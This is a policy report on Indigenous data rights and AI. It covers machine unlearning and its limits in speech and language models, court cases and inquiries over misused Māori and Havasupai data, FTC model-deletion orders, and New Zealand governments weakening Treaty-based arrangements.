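Fifty recordings is a tiny withdrawal compared with the roughly 200,000 that Te Hiku's volunteers made in ten days. If those 200,000 were scattered through a training set, removing them would mean retraining everything. Splitting the data into more shards helps only with small withdrawals. With 1,000 shards, removing 50 records affects about 49 shards, but removing 10,000 affects practically all of them. Each shard's model also has only a thousandth of the data to learn from.

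The developer could instead put all of a community's data in one shard. If the community then withdrew, the developer would only have to retrain one small model or switch it off. But the developer would have to know before training whose data it was. The system would also need to send Māori speech to the one model trained on Māori, because the other 19 would otherwise outvote it. A recording that involves several peoples would still not clearly belong in any one shard.

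A developer can therefore honour a withdrawal request from one person more easily than one from a whole people. If a contract lets the developer refuse "disproportionate" requests, the collective right to withdraw could be weaker than the individual one.

### Approximate unlearning

In approximate unlearning, a developer adjusts the existing model to try to remove the influence of chosen data. Ordinary training changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce its error on the training examples. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, changes them to increase the error on the withdrawn data. Many methods also train on some of the remaining data to protect the model's other abilities. The developer then tests whether the model can still produce the information that was meant to be removed.

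*Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested removing private information from a model that answers questions about speech. The study first trained the model until it had thoroughly memorised the information, then applied gradient ascent for up to 25 passes through the data.

| Passes | Private information leaked | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
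| 0 | 49.4% | 65.3% |
| 5 | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 65.1% |
| 15 | 9.7% | 62.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 53.2% |
| 25 | 1.0% | 37.0% |

Fifteen passes cut leaks by about 80% and lowered the model's score on ordinary questions by only three points. But a community that wants a sacred story gone would probably not accept this compromise, because the model would still reveal the story one time in ten. Getting that rate down to 1% lowered the score on ordinary questions by over two-fifths.

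In speech recognition, the way forgetting is measured presents another difficulty. In *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), researchers tried to make Whisper-Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, forget one speaker from 1,000 hours of English speech. They measured forgetting by the word error rate on that person's speech, reasoning that some people may not want a system to be able to transcribe them. If an elder's family withdrew her recordings, success by this measure would mean that the system could no longer transcribe her speech.

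Most developers want a speech recogniser that works for any speaker. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not shown how to remove the traces of particular speakers and still transcribe them accurately, because models represent a person's voice and language together. This matters even more for a small dialect, where removing the traces of a few elders could make transcription less accurate for everyone who talks like them. Neither of these papers covers removing a whole language, as mmitchell requested.

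### How often removed knowledge returns

Most unlearning research concerns text. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three standard benchmarks. In TOFU, researchers train a model on facts about invented authors and then try to erase some of those facts. MUSE uses Harry Potter books and news articles, and tests whether the model retains their exact wording and general knowledge of their content. WMDP tests whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons.

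A model can pass these tests and still contain the information. Quantisation, for example, can bring it back. Developers routinely use this method to make models smaller and cheaper to run. It rounds each parameter to one of a few values, 16 in the 4-bit version. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.49 and the nearest permitted value to both is 0.5, rounding cancels the change.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. The models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% after quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, to 4 bits. In *DurableUn* (2026), Khan and Sohel tested seven methods on a Llama model and also found that 4-bit rounding restored content in models that had passed an audit, though 8-bit rounding did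 not. None of the seven methods combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding.

With newer methods, rounding restores less of the removed knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its method, 4-bit rounding raised the score for knowledge of the removed news articles from 19.4 to 28.8 but lowered the score for the removed books from 30.9 to 25.5. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery with its method, although rounding made the model somewhat worse in general. Both sets of researchers were testing their own methods, but their results suggest that engineers can reduce recovery through rounding.

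Relearning is harder to prevent. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2025), Deeb and Roger took models that had undergone unlearning, retrained them on some of the removed facts, and tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information was still in them. Anyone with the model file and a few of the removed texts could try the same thing.

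*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) tests unlearning by giving the same brief retraining to the unlearned model and to one that never saw the withdrawn data. The comparison is needed because any model can learn a fact it is taught. If the unlearned model recovers the material consistently faster, it probably kept some of it. A community could write this test into an agreement, but the developer would have to train the comparison model, and for a very large system that is the expense unlearning was meant to avoid.

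*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that facts erased from a model in one language often remain available in others. In one test in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), researchers applied gradient ascent only in English, and the model still reproduced the material almost perfectly in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian. But its exact-match score in English had fallen only to about 0.9 out of 1, so this result may mostly reflect weak unlearning.

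A developer who removes a Māori story should therefore check for it in English as well. The first paper offers a partial remedy that targets the parts of the model that languages share. It worked in tests of up to 12 languages, although the researchers trained on only three of them.

For now these are mostly laboratory results. According to *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), developers don't yet widely use unlearning in public language models. A company that promises unlearning today is offering to reduce what the model reveals, and a contract should describe it that way.

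### Measures before training

Removing data from a trained model is expensive or unreliable, so it makes sense to control data before anyone trains on it. Local Contexts, an organisation that supports Indigenous data rights, provides labels that a community can adapt and attach to a recording, photograph or dataset. A community might use a label to ask users to credit a particular people, avoid commercial use or respect limits on who may listen. IEEE 2890, a recommended practice from an international engineering association, covers the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, the record of which people and place it came from.

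Both would help a developer who wants to ask permission or keep a community's data in its own shard. But a label doesn't have the legal force of a licence, and following a recommended practice is voluntary. A scraper that copies an audio file without its catalogue page may also miss the label. These tools would be much stronger if a law or a funder required developers to keep the labels and exclude restricted files, because an auditor could then check whether they had done so.

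A secure data enclave gives a community more control. Approved users analyse the data on a protected computer and can't take copies away, much as researchers do at the First Nations Information Governance Centre's office in Ottawa. But a model trained in the enclave may memorise some of the data, so a developer who takes the model away could take that data too. To keep control, the community has to keep the trained model inside the enclave and let outsiders send it questions. The community can then switch the model off, but it has to pay for the computers for as long as people use the model.

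Te Hiku's approach starts earlier, with where the data is hosted. Global video and audio platforms require users to sign over certain rights, so the station built its own platform, called Whare Kōrero, or "house of speech". Lee reports that around 20 Māori radio stations now use it. Hosting data this way is possession in the OCAP sense, and it doesn't depend on a scraper detecting a label.

Material that is already public needs a different approach, because the community may not know it exists. IKTRACE, from researchers at Carleton University in Canada, searches academic writing for Indigenous knowledge. Inuit partners helped define nine subject areas, such as food, land and governance. The researchers then applied three kinds of language software to 417 public documents (about 31,000 pages) on the Canadian Arctic.

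The first kind picked out names of peoples, places and organisations. An expert reviewed a fifth of the results and accepted 94.87% of them. The second looked for sentences with related meanings. Three experts checked 105 of these and judged that 65% were in the right category and 78% would be useful to communities. The third used a large language model, which sometimes invented or misattributed connections.

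These figures measure how much of what IKTRACE found was right. They don't measure how much it missed, which matters more to a community that wants to keep its knowledge out of a training set. The reviewers were researchers who work with Indigenous communities, and review by community members is still to come. For now, the software is better suited to helping a people see what others have written about them than to filtering training data. An index of Indigenous knowledge could also help scrapers find that knowledge, so it matters who controls the index.

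### Corrections that leave the data in place

Developers can change what a model produces without removing what it learned. The simplest method is to block an output. Whisper first predicts the language of the audio, then transcribes in that language. Gandhi suggested setting the probability of Māori to zero, so that Whisper would never predict it. This requires only a small settings change, not retraining, but whoever runs the model can reverse it. It would also deny the tool to Māori speakers who want it, and the 1,381 hours of Māori audio used in training would still influence the model.

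Blocking works better for a narrow restriction. A company could stop its chatbot from reciting a particular ceremonial text, for example, and update the filter when the community reports a new way around it. But the company would need a description of the text, which the community may not want to share.

Further training can help a great deal when the problem is poor quality. Asonitis and colleagues trained a Whisper model on their parliamentary and broadcast recordings and cut its word error rate by an average of 60.8% across 21 languages. In Samoan the rate fell from 472% to 39%, though the test speech came from the same source as the training data. The average cut was 58.3% across 16 languages with an independent test. Most of the improvement came from the first 200 hours of recordings, which is more than many small languages have. They report no results for Inuktitut or Māori.

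This kind of correction is awkward for a community, which has to supply more speech to fix a model that somebody trained without its consent. The correction also requires people who can recognise the mistakes, as Te Hiku's specialists did with the "wh" error. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's researchers explain that they wrote detailed rules for comparing English transcripts but only basic ones for other languages, because of "our lack of linguistic knowledge".

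A chatbot can also look up answers in a collection that the community maintains, instead of relying on what it learned in training. The IKTRACE researchers want to explore systems that defer to community-approved sources and credit them. The community could then correct or withdraw an entry immediately, without retraining the model. The model might still contain an older or distorted version, so the developer would have to test whether it uses that version after the entry is withdrawn.

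Who can make these corrections depends on how the developer released the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, only the company can correct it, but the correction reaches every user of that service. With a published model like Whisper, a community can download a copy and correct it without asking anyone, but everyone else can keep using the uncorrected version.

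## Court cases and inquiries into misused Indigenous data

A community that can't get its data back by asking can sue or press for an official inquiry. Four disputes show what this can achieve. They concern blood samples in Arizona, vaccination records and census forms in New Zealand, and the digital rules in a Pacific trade agreement. None was a claim against an AI developer, but they raise problems that also arise with AI, such as reuse of data without consent and competing claims to represent a people. The Waitangi Tribunal came closest to recognising a collective right over data, but it had no power to enforce one.

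### The Havasupai blood samples

Between 1990 and 1994, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, for genetic studies of type 2 diabetes. In 2003, tribal members discovered that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, according to *Arizona State University Case*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Institutes of Health.

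The migration research did a kind of harm that individual privacy doesn't cover. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* describes a student's thesis that used Havasupai DNA to argue that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia across the Bering Strait. The Havasupai teach that they originated in the canyon, and their claim to be its guardians rests on that origin. The thesis therefore affected every Havasupai, including those who had never given blood.

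Donors said they had consented to diabetes research, but the form they signed referred broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. The geneticist who led the work denied doing anything wrong.

The tribe sued in 2004. Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities* lists the grounds as lack of informed consent, violation of civil rights, unapproved use of data and breach of medical confidentiality. The plaintiffs also alleged harm to the "cultural and religious privacy" of the tribe as a whole, according to Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case*. A trial court dismissed the case, and an appeal court revived it in 2008. Both rulings were about whether the plaintiffs had given the university proper notice of their claims, so no judge decided whether a tribe can have privacy of its own.

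The parties settled in April 2010. The Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the university, paid $700,000 to 41 tribal members, an average of about $17,000 each, and agreed to work with the tribe on health, education and economic development (Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010)). The university returned about 200 blood samples, and members marked the return with a ceremony (The State Press' *ABOR settles lawsuit with Havasupai tribe over blood samples* (2010)). The terms also covered data from the studies, according to Phoenix New Times. The settlement gave the tribe collective benefits but set no legal precedent.

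The Havasupai case has influenced research mainly through teaching. The NIH slides use it to show the limits of broad consent, in which donors agree once to future research of many kinds, and suggest extra restrictions for groups that might find particular topics sensitive. US federal rules have since changed too, although it's hard to know how much the case contributed. The rules now acknowledge tribal law, and consent forms must tell donors whether researchers might remove identifying details from their samples and reuse them without asking again. Unless a tribe's own law or a funder requires more, donors can't veto that reuse later.

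### A Māori provider sues for vaccination data

In 2021, a Māori organisation in New Zealand went to court to make the government share more Māori data. Te Pou Matakana, which trades as the Whānau Ora Commissioning Agency, funds Māori-run health and social services across the North Island. During an outbreak of Covid's Delta variant, it asked the Ministry of Health for the contact details and vaccination status of every Māori person on the island who had not had two doses. By 19 October, 45.8% of eligible Māori had received both doses, compared with 67.4% of the whole eligible population.

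The ministry shared records of people the agency's providers already served. For everyone else, it offered maps of small areas, each with roughly 100 to 200 residents. The agency's data company replied with the example of Awhitu, a rural area where staff might have to search 20 kilometres of road for 25 unvaccinated Māori among 195 residents.

New Zealand's health privacy code lets an agency disclose records without consent if asking each person is impracticable and the disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious threat to health. Both sides accepted that the threat was serious and that asking everyone was impracticable, so they argued only about whether disclosure was necessary. The ministry thought less intrusive methods might work. It also cited divided opinion among Māori, and warnings from the chairs of district health boards that sharing names would damage confidence in the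 health system and expose unvaccinated people to bullying.

Justice Gwyn (2021) set the refusal aside on 1 November in *Te Pou Matakana Limited v Attorney-General*. She held that the ministry had to use evidence to assess how well disclosure would work, what harm it would do, and whether a less intrusive option would be equally effective. The ministry had shown no evidence that the maps would work. It had also given the details of some unvaccinated Māori to Healthline, a telephone health service that isn't Māori-run. Healthline made 5,785 calls in four days and booked 647 vaccinations.

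Her second ground was Te Tiriti. The government had publicly promised to uphold it in the vaccination programme, and she found that this gave the agency a legitimate expectation, a principle under which courts can hold public bodies to their promises. She also found that the ministry had not given Te Tiriti adequate regard when it made its decision. This suggests that published principles can have some legal force. If a ministry publicly commits to Māori data governance for its AI systems, a Māori organisation could plausibly use the same argument. The court would still be reviewing how the ministry made its decision, and it would usually send the decision back to the ministry.

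### The second ruling and the question of who can consent

Four days later the ministry refused again and proposed to work out with iwi, region by region, what data to share. Some iwi leaders objected to the agency itself. According to the minutes of one meeting, the Data Iwi Leaders Group, which had signed the Mana Ōrite agreement with Stats NZ, said the agency was not "Te Tiriti based". Te Ākitai, an Auckland iwi with 135 members, didn't want the agency to have the data. Officials delayed releasing records on 27,459 unvaccinated Māori in Auckland while they decided how to respond, although the great majority of those people's iwi strongly supported the release.

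Gwyn ruled against the ministry in her second judgment of 2021, also called *Te Pou Matakana Limited v Attorney-General*, on 6 December. She found that the ministry's consultation had in effect required iwi authorisation, which the privacy code doesn't require. She relied on Carwyn Jones, an expert in tikanga (Māori customary law), whose evidence the ministry did not challenge. Jones said that consulting each iwi might be necessary in ordinary times, but that protecting people's lives came first in a pandemic. The ministry had also shared similar records with non-Māori services without consulting iwi, and had not given the agency a fair chance to answer objections.

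John Tamihere, the agency's chief executive, pointed out a practical problem with an iwi veto. Fewer than 5% of Māori descend from only one iwi, and the ministry's vaccination records didn't list iwi. A refusal by one iwi would have blocked help for people who also belonged to several others.

The court thus required attention to Te Tiriti but gave iwi no right to refuse. The ruling is narrow because it rests on unchallenged evidence about an emergency and on a rule about threats to health. A company that wanted the same records to train a commercial model would get little help from it.

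According to the Ministry of Health's *High Court Decision On Sharing Māori COVID-19 Vaccination Data*, Gwyn told the ministry to finish deciding about the remaining regions within three working days and to reconsider how it treated people with only one dose. She didn't order it to hand over everything. The ministry released the information soon afterwards, on condition that the agency securely delete it by the end of June 2022, according to a case note by New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner. The data eventually covered most Māori over 12 in the North Island, except people who had opted out of data sharing.

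### Manurewa Marae and the findings against government agencies

Te Pou Matakana was soon handling census forms as well. By mid-April 2023 only about 60% of Māori in south Auckland had returned theirs, and Stats NZ offered the agency $5 million to collect 50,000 more from Māori across the city. Manurewa Marae, a Māori community centre in south Auckland, carried out some of the visits, which its workers combined with a winter health campaign and help with enrolling to vote.

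In June 2024, news media reported allegations that marae staff had photocopied census forms and that someone had used the information to target Māori voters at the 2023 election. The allegations came largely from people who had worked at the marae. A related allegation concerned vaccination data. The providers denied any misuse. Pania Gray and Michael Heron, a senior barrister, led the main inquiry, and Stats NZ commissioned its own investigation. The government published both reports in February 2025.

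Gray and Heron (2024), in *Inquiry into how government agencies protected personal information*, reserved their clearest criticism for the agencies:

- Stats NZ gave Te Pou Matakana the addresses of households that hadn't responded before it understood how the agency would handle and destroy them. It never finished its privacy assessment. In May 2023 one of its employees reported that completed forms were sitting at the marae, and nobody dealt with the report.
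- Stats NZ staff also dropped the confidentiality certificates that census workers normally sign, without the Government Statistician's approval. Breaking such a certificate is a crime, but nobody can break a certificate they never signed.
- The health agencies wrote suitable limits on data use into their contracts but gave themselves no right to audit. Once a provider had downloaded a file, officials had no control over it. The registers that staff used at vaccination clinics were much safer because users could search and update them but couldn't download them.
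- Te Puni Kōkiri, the Māori development ministry, had good contract terms on conflicts of interest and never used them.

They did not find that the two other agencies they examined, the Ministry of Social Development and the children's ministry, had shared the relevant data. They couldn't establish whether managers at the Ministry of Social Development had heard the allegations before the media did.

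The missing audit rights also weaken the result of the 2021 litigation. The ministry had made deletion a condition of releasing the vaccination data. In June 2024, two years after the deadline, the ministry asked Te Pou Matakana whether it had deleted the data, and Te Pou Matakana gave an assurance that it had. The assurance may well be true, but the contract gave the ministry no way to check. According to RNZ's *Health NZ leaves sensitive data unsecure, inquiry finds* (2025), Health New Zealand, which had taken over most of this data sharing, did not know about the gap in its contracts until the inquiry exposed it.

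### The findings about the providers

Gray and Heron said much less about whether the community organisations did wrong. Their terms of reference didn't let them decide whether a provider had used personal information for an improper purpose. Police were investigating separately, and the inquiry referred several questions to the Privacy Commissioner. One concerned an alleged text-message campaign for Te Pāti Māori, a political party, using details collected at vaccination appointments.

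Te Pou Matakana said that workers were supposed to seal completed forms in front of the family and post them. Staff at the marae accepted that, for a time, completed forms had come back there instead. Some people said that staff then sent the forms on each day, while others said that staff photocopied them or typed them into a computer and kept the originals. Gray and Heron saw evidence that the marae hadn't always kept census answers separate from information that the providers collected for their own reporting. The providers' information went into a database owned by Te Whānau o Waipareira Trust, another of the Māori providers.

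In the health part of the inquiry, Health New Zealand accepted Manurewa Marae's assurances about its use of health data but said it had not received satisfactory ones from the other two providers, Te Pou Matakana and Waipareira. It stopped supplying data to Te Pou Matakana in June 2024. Te Pou Matakana and Waipareira both said they had asked Health New Zealand to clarify its request and received no reply. Health New Zealand said it couldn't find any such message.

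Te Pou Matakana defended its training of census workers as part of a "for Māori, by Māori" approach that depended on its autonomy. This defence has some merit, because Stats NZ had hired it to do things differently, and its teams reached households that the official collectors had missed. But an organisation's independence from government doesn't protect the people whose forms it holds. A Māori auditor independent of both Stats NZ and Te Pou Matakana could have protected those people while respecting the organisation's autonomy. British Columbia's joint working group provides a simpler version of this check on research teams.

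Mark Sowden, the head of Stats NZ, left his job, and the Public Service Commission asked agencies to suspend new contracts and extensions with all three providers (RNZ's *Stats NZ boss to step down after Manurewa Marae election inquiry* (2025)). Stats NZ apologised and accepted the findings of both reports. The marae continued to deny misuse but admitted that it should have handled completed forms better, and it began reviewing its systems (RNZ's *Manurewa Marae election inquiry 'served as a wake-up call'* (2025)).

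So the government held the community bodies to account, but mainly as their customer. It could threaten their income quickly, before anyone had ruled on misuse and without distinguishing the marae from the two organisations whose assurances Health New Zealand had rejected. The people whose forms stayed at the marae got nothing from this. Gray and Heron called personal information a taonga, but they applied ordinary privacy and contract standards, under which each person would have to complain individually. As in the Te Urewera huts case, insiders had to expose the problem.

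### The Tribunal's report on digital trade rules

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, limits its members' power to restrict data transfers across borders, require local storage or demand access to software source code. Several measures in the Māori Data Governance Model could conflict with these limits, including its suggested ban on storing certain Māori data overseas. Claimants asked the Waitangi Tribunal whether New Zealand had breached Te Tiriti by agreeing to these limits.

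The Waitangi Tribunal (2021) found that the Crown fell short of its duty of active protection by relying on exceptions in the trade agreement to protect Māori interests. It described mātauranga Māori, or Māori knowledge, as a taonga at the heart of Māori identity that can't readily be balanced against other trade objectives. The Tribunal said the Crown should not decide the matter unilaterally and recognised that Māori could not resolve it alone, in effect calling for a joint decision.

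The harm was losing freedom to make rules later, so nobody had to show that a company had misused a particular dataset. Ngā Toki Whakarururanga's *Mātauranga Māori, Data and Digital Trade* interprets the finding as being about restrictions on adopting Māori systems of data governance in future. This idea is useful for AI because a government can sign away powers over source code or data storage years before it knows which systems it will want to inspect.

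But the Tribunal made no recommendations, and the digital rules stayed in force. It declined to call for a halt to digital trade negotiations because the Crown's position had shifted during the five-year inquiry and a policy review was under way. Recommendations wouldn't have bound the government anyway, since the Tribunal can only advise except in narrow cases, mostly about the return of certain land. The claimants' most tangible gain was Ngā Toki Whakarururanga, a Māori voice on trade policy that came out of mediation over secrecy and consultation in the trade talks.

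### Returning a sample and deleting a model

The Havasupai remedy was unusually complete because blood samples are physical objects, and the university can't run more tests on them once the tribe has them back. But returning the samples didn't withdraw the papers and theses that researchers had already written.

The nearest equivalent for AI is an order to delete a model from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about face recognition and used their photos to develop its own face recognition technology. Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had built using users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms derived from data it had collected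 from children without their parents' permission.

These orders require the company to give up the whole model, which avoids the technical difficulty of removing one group's data from a trained model. They also take away what the company gained from breaking the rules, which deleting the data alone wouldn't do. A company that breaches such an order risks fines.

The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and tell third parties to do the same. It is the closest of these precedents to the misidentification of Māori shoppers in New Zealand supermarkets, because it dealt with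 harm from using a system as well as from collecting data.

| Remedy | Who can start the process | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of samples | Donors or a tribe, by suing | Possession of the samples | Published research |
| Order to retake a decision | Someone affected by a public body's decision | The refusal or approval | Most of the official's discretion |
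| Tribunal finding | Māori claimants, against the Crown | Official recognition of a breach | The law or treaty at issue |
| Suspension of contracts | The government | The provider's future work | Copies already made |
| Model deletion | The regulator | The company's data and model | Copies the company can't recall |

An Indigenous people couldn't obtain a model-deletion order for itself, because the FTC chooses which cases to bring. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. Everalbum had made promises to its users, but a developer that copies recordings from a public website has usually promised the speakers nothing, so the FTC would have to argue that the copying was unfair. All three companies also agreed to their orders. A large developer would probably fight an order that threatened its main model, especially if the community's recordings made up a fraction of a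 percent of the training data.

Suing the developer directly would be difficult for other reasons. Judicial review and the Waitangi Tribunal apply to governments and public bodies. The Havasupai had a case based on consent and medical confidentiality because researchers had dealt with them in person, but a developer that scrapes data has no such contact. Copyright can work against a developer, but it protects owners of particular works and generally doesn't cover an oral tradition that nobody owns individually. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over pirated books. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not to delete its models.

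Among Indigenous claimants, an organisation that made its own recordings, holds the copyright and can prove that a developer copied them probably has the best chance of winning. A broadcaster like Te Hiku Media might qualify. But it would be suing as a copyright owner, so a judge could rule in its favour without deciding whether its people have any collective right over their language.

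## Agreements that governments weakened or ended

Between 2024 and 2026, governments in New Zealand and British Columbia ended, or set out to end, several arrangements that gave Indigenous peoples a say in public decisions. The cause was usually an election or a coalition deal rather than a finding that the arrangement had failed. The cases therefore show how long such arrangements last after the politicians who granted them leave office, which depends largely on the legal instrument behind each one and who can change it.

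### Te Aka Whai Ora, 2022 to 2024

Te Aka Whai Ora, the Māori Health Authority, opened on 1 July 2022 under the Pae Ora (Healthy Futures) Act 2022, which also replaced 20 district health boards with a national agency, Health New Zealand. The Authority paid for services run by Māori providers, monitored how well the rest of the system served Māori, and wrote the national health plan jointly with Health New Zealand. The minister approved that plan and appointed the Authority's board, so even at its strongest the Authority shared decisions with another public body under a minister's control.

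An ordinary statute created the Authority, so a simple majority in Parliament could abolish it. National, ACT and New Zealand First, which had all opposed it, formed a government after the 2023 election. They introduced the bill to abolish it on 27 February 2024 and passed it under urgency, without the usual public submissions. The Waitangi Tribunal had planned to hear an urgent claim about the closure that week, but it can't inquire into a bill that is before Parliament. The Authority closed on 30 June, two years after it opened. In November the Tribunal found that the Crown had breached Treaty principles.

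Shane Reti, the health minister, argued for making decisions closer to homes and hapū than a national authority could. Supporters of the authority replied that a separate body was needed because the general health system had left Māori with shorter lives and worse care. The authority's two years of operation were too short to settle the argument, because life expectancy and chronic disease change far more slowly.

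Health New Zealand took over most of the Authority's staff and its contracts with Māori providers, and the regional iwi-Māori partnership boards stayed in the Act. A clinic could therefore keep its funding while control of that funding passed to an agency that Māori didn't run.

### A promise to keep Mana Whakahono ā Rohe

Mana Whakahono ā Rohe are agreements between councils and iwi about how iwi take part in planning. Parliament created them in 2017 by amending the Resource Management Act 1991. They set procedures for sharing information, preparing plans and carrying out Treaty settlements, but elected councillors keep the final decision, according to The Spinoff's *The scrapping of Mana Whakahono ā Rohe agreements, explained*. Councils must follow these procedures, so the agreements are a guaranteed form of consultation in the five levels of say.

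The government drafted two bills to replace the 1991 Act. In a December 2025 fact sheet, *The New Planning System*, the Ministry for the Environment promised to maintain any of these agreements that already existed or that iwi had initiated. Nobody could start a new one under the new system unless a Treaty settlement provided for it.

Chris Bishop, the minister in charge, announced on 20 July 2026 that eight agreements had existed when the bills were introduced and that councils and iwi had since agreed or initiated several dozen more. The National Party's *Better planning for growth and environment* (2026) records that the increase concerned ministers, so Cabinet decided that none of the agreements would carry over. The government had probably caused much of the increase it cited for breaking its promise, because its cut-off gave iwi without an agreement a reason to hurry.

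Federated Farmers, which represents farm owners, had lobbied for the change. Bishop acknowledged this but denied that the government was pushing iwi out of planning, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Government scraps Mana Whakahono ā Rohe deals*. Councils may instead sign "iwi participation agreements", which cover only statutory planning steps and Treaty settlement obligations.

The announcement affected Horizons Regional Council's work with iwi before Parliament voted. The council, in the lower North Island, had 11 processes under way with 14 iwi entities, at stages from early scoping to a draft agreement. Its officers advised that there wasn't time to finish any of them, and councillors agreed to wind them all down, Te Ao Māori News reported. The council had promised each entity up to $10,000 towards its costs, or up to $140,000 in total. It decided to keep that promise to iwi that had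 already committed resources.

Parliament passed both bills in September 2026 (Xinhua's *New Zealand passes legislation for new resource management system*, 2026), and by the end of the month they had become the Planning Act and the Natural Environment Act (New Zealand Government's *New planning laws receive Royal assent*, 2026). Horizons' officers had advised that every process in the region would end on enactment if the bills included the July change. Councils still handle consents under the 1991 Act during the transition, so an iwi with a signed agreement needs to check the new Acts' transitional provisions to see exactly when and how they affect the agreement.

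The agreements had been available for nine years, and the country's first was made in 2020 on the West Coast of the South Island. The official promise to keep them lasted seven months. Horizons will continue with its memoranda of understanding, iwi environmental plans and settlement commitments, which don't depend on the abolished agreements.

### The "take into account" limit

Many New Zealand statutes have a Treaty clause, which tells officials how much weight to give the principles of the Treaty. Where an agency must "give effect to" the principles, a court can overturn a decision that is inconsistent with them. An agency that must "take into account" the principles has to consider them properly but may then decide that something else matters more.

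In their 2023 coalition agreement, National and New Zealand First promised to make references to the Treaty principles more specific or repeal them. Cabinet made its decisions on 19 Acts on 23 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of legislation including reference to the principles of the Treaty*. It decided that where an Act needs a Treaty standard, the standard should be no higher than "take into account". It also decided to repeal several clauses. The review excluded settlement Acts and Acts that might underpin specific agreements between the Crown and Māori.

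Justice Minister Paul Goldsmith explained the reasons to iwi leaders in a letter of 2 April, *Review of references to the Treaty of Waitangi*. He wrote that stronger wording such as "give effect" didn't promote "balanced consideration of all relevant factors", and that consistent wording would make compliance easier. He gave the leaders until 24 April to comment in writing. Cabinet had made its decisions, but he said ministers were open to discussing changes with their colleagues.

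By Goldsmith's count, the limit would apply to ten of the Acts. Cabinet also wanted the standard approach used in future legislation, so that approach could affect a later statute on AI or Māori data. A drafter who wanted such a statute to require agencies to give effect to the Treaty would have to persuade Cabinet to make an exception.

### Three accounts of section 14(a)

Section 14(a) of the Data and Statistics Act 2022 is the most important provision for data. It requires the Government Statistician, who heads official statistics, to recognise and respect the Crown's responsibility to give effect to Treaty principles. The Statistician does this by recognising Māori interests when carrying out the job. Ministers and officials have described the section's future differently.

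| Account | What would happen to section 14(a) |
|---|---|
| Goldsmith's letter, April 2026 | Parliament would specify the Māori interests, or keep the clause if that proved impractical or too limiting |
| Ministry of Justice's account of the review | A "descriptive" provision would replace the broad one |
| ACT's statement, May 2026 | The Act appears in a list of those moving to "take into account" |

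The first two accounts are compatible, although the ministry doesn't mention the option of keeping the clause. ACT's *Treaty Reference Review Complete… “Treaty Principles” Still Exist* describes a different change. Goldsmith's letter is the better source because he was the responsible minister and discussed this section by number, while ACT's party statement only lists the Acts. His account also leaves the most room for the clause to survive.

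The wording could affect how agencies use official data in AI. Under the current clause, Māori can argue that they have an interest in whether an agency trains a model on census records, even though nobody mentioned AI when Parliament passed the Act. Replacing the clause with a list would give officials clearer instructions but make any unlisted interest harder to defend. A "take into account" standard would still let Māori raise their interest in AI training, but the Statistician could decide against them after considering their case.

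None of these versions gives Māori a vote. The clause is still somewhat useful, because it would continue to apply if the Mana Ōrite agreement between iwi leaders and Stats NZ lapsed.

### The Tribunal's findings and the November election

In April 2026, claimants from Ngāti Hine, a northern Māori group, challenged the February decision. The Waitangi Tribunal (2026) heard the case over two days in June and released *Te Tinihanga o Ngā Mātāpono* on 31 July. It found that Cabinet had acted on a flawed rationale and without supporting evidence. The Tribunal also found that ministers had not properly informed themselves of the effects on Māori, had put coalition commitments ahead of informed policy, and had made the main decisions without meaningful engagement.

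The Tribunal predicted poorer health and environmental outcomes for Māori if the changes became law, but no agency had yet worked under the lower standard. Its findings about process are firmer because they concern what ministers had already done. Goldsmith's letter to iwi leaders, written more than five weeks after Cabinet made its decisions, supports the complaint about timing.

The Tribunal recommended that the Crown pause, keep every Treaty clause at its present strength until the Crown had a coherent reason for change, and design any reform with Māori. The government could lawfully ignore these recommendations. Unlike in the health authority case, the Tribunal reported before ministers had introduced a bill, when the policy could still change.

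Cabinet can't amend a statute by itself, so the existing clauses remain law until Parliament changes them. After the November election, it is uncertain whether Parliament will. The final count gave National, ACT and New Zealand First 65 seats, one short of a majority, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori couldn't form a majority even with the centrist Opportunity Party.

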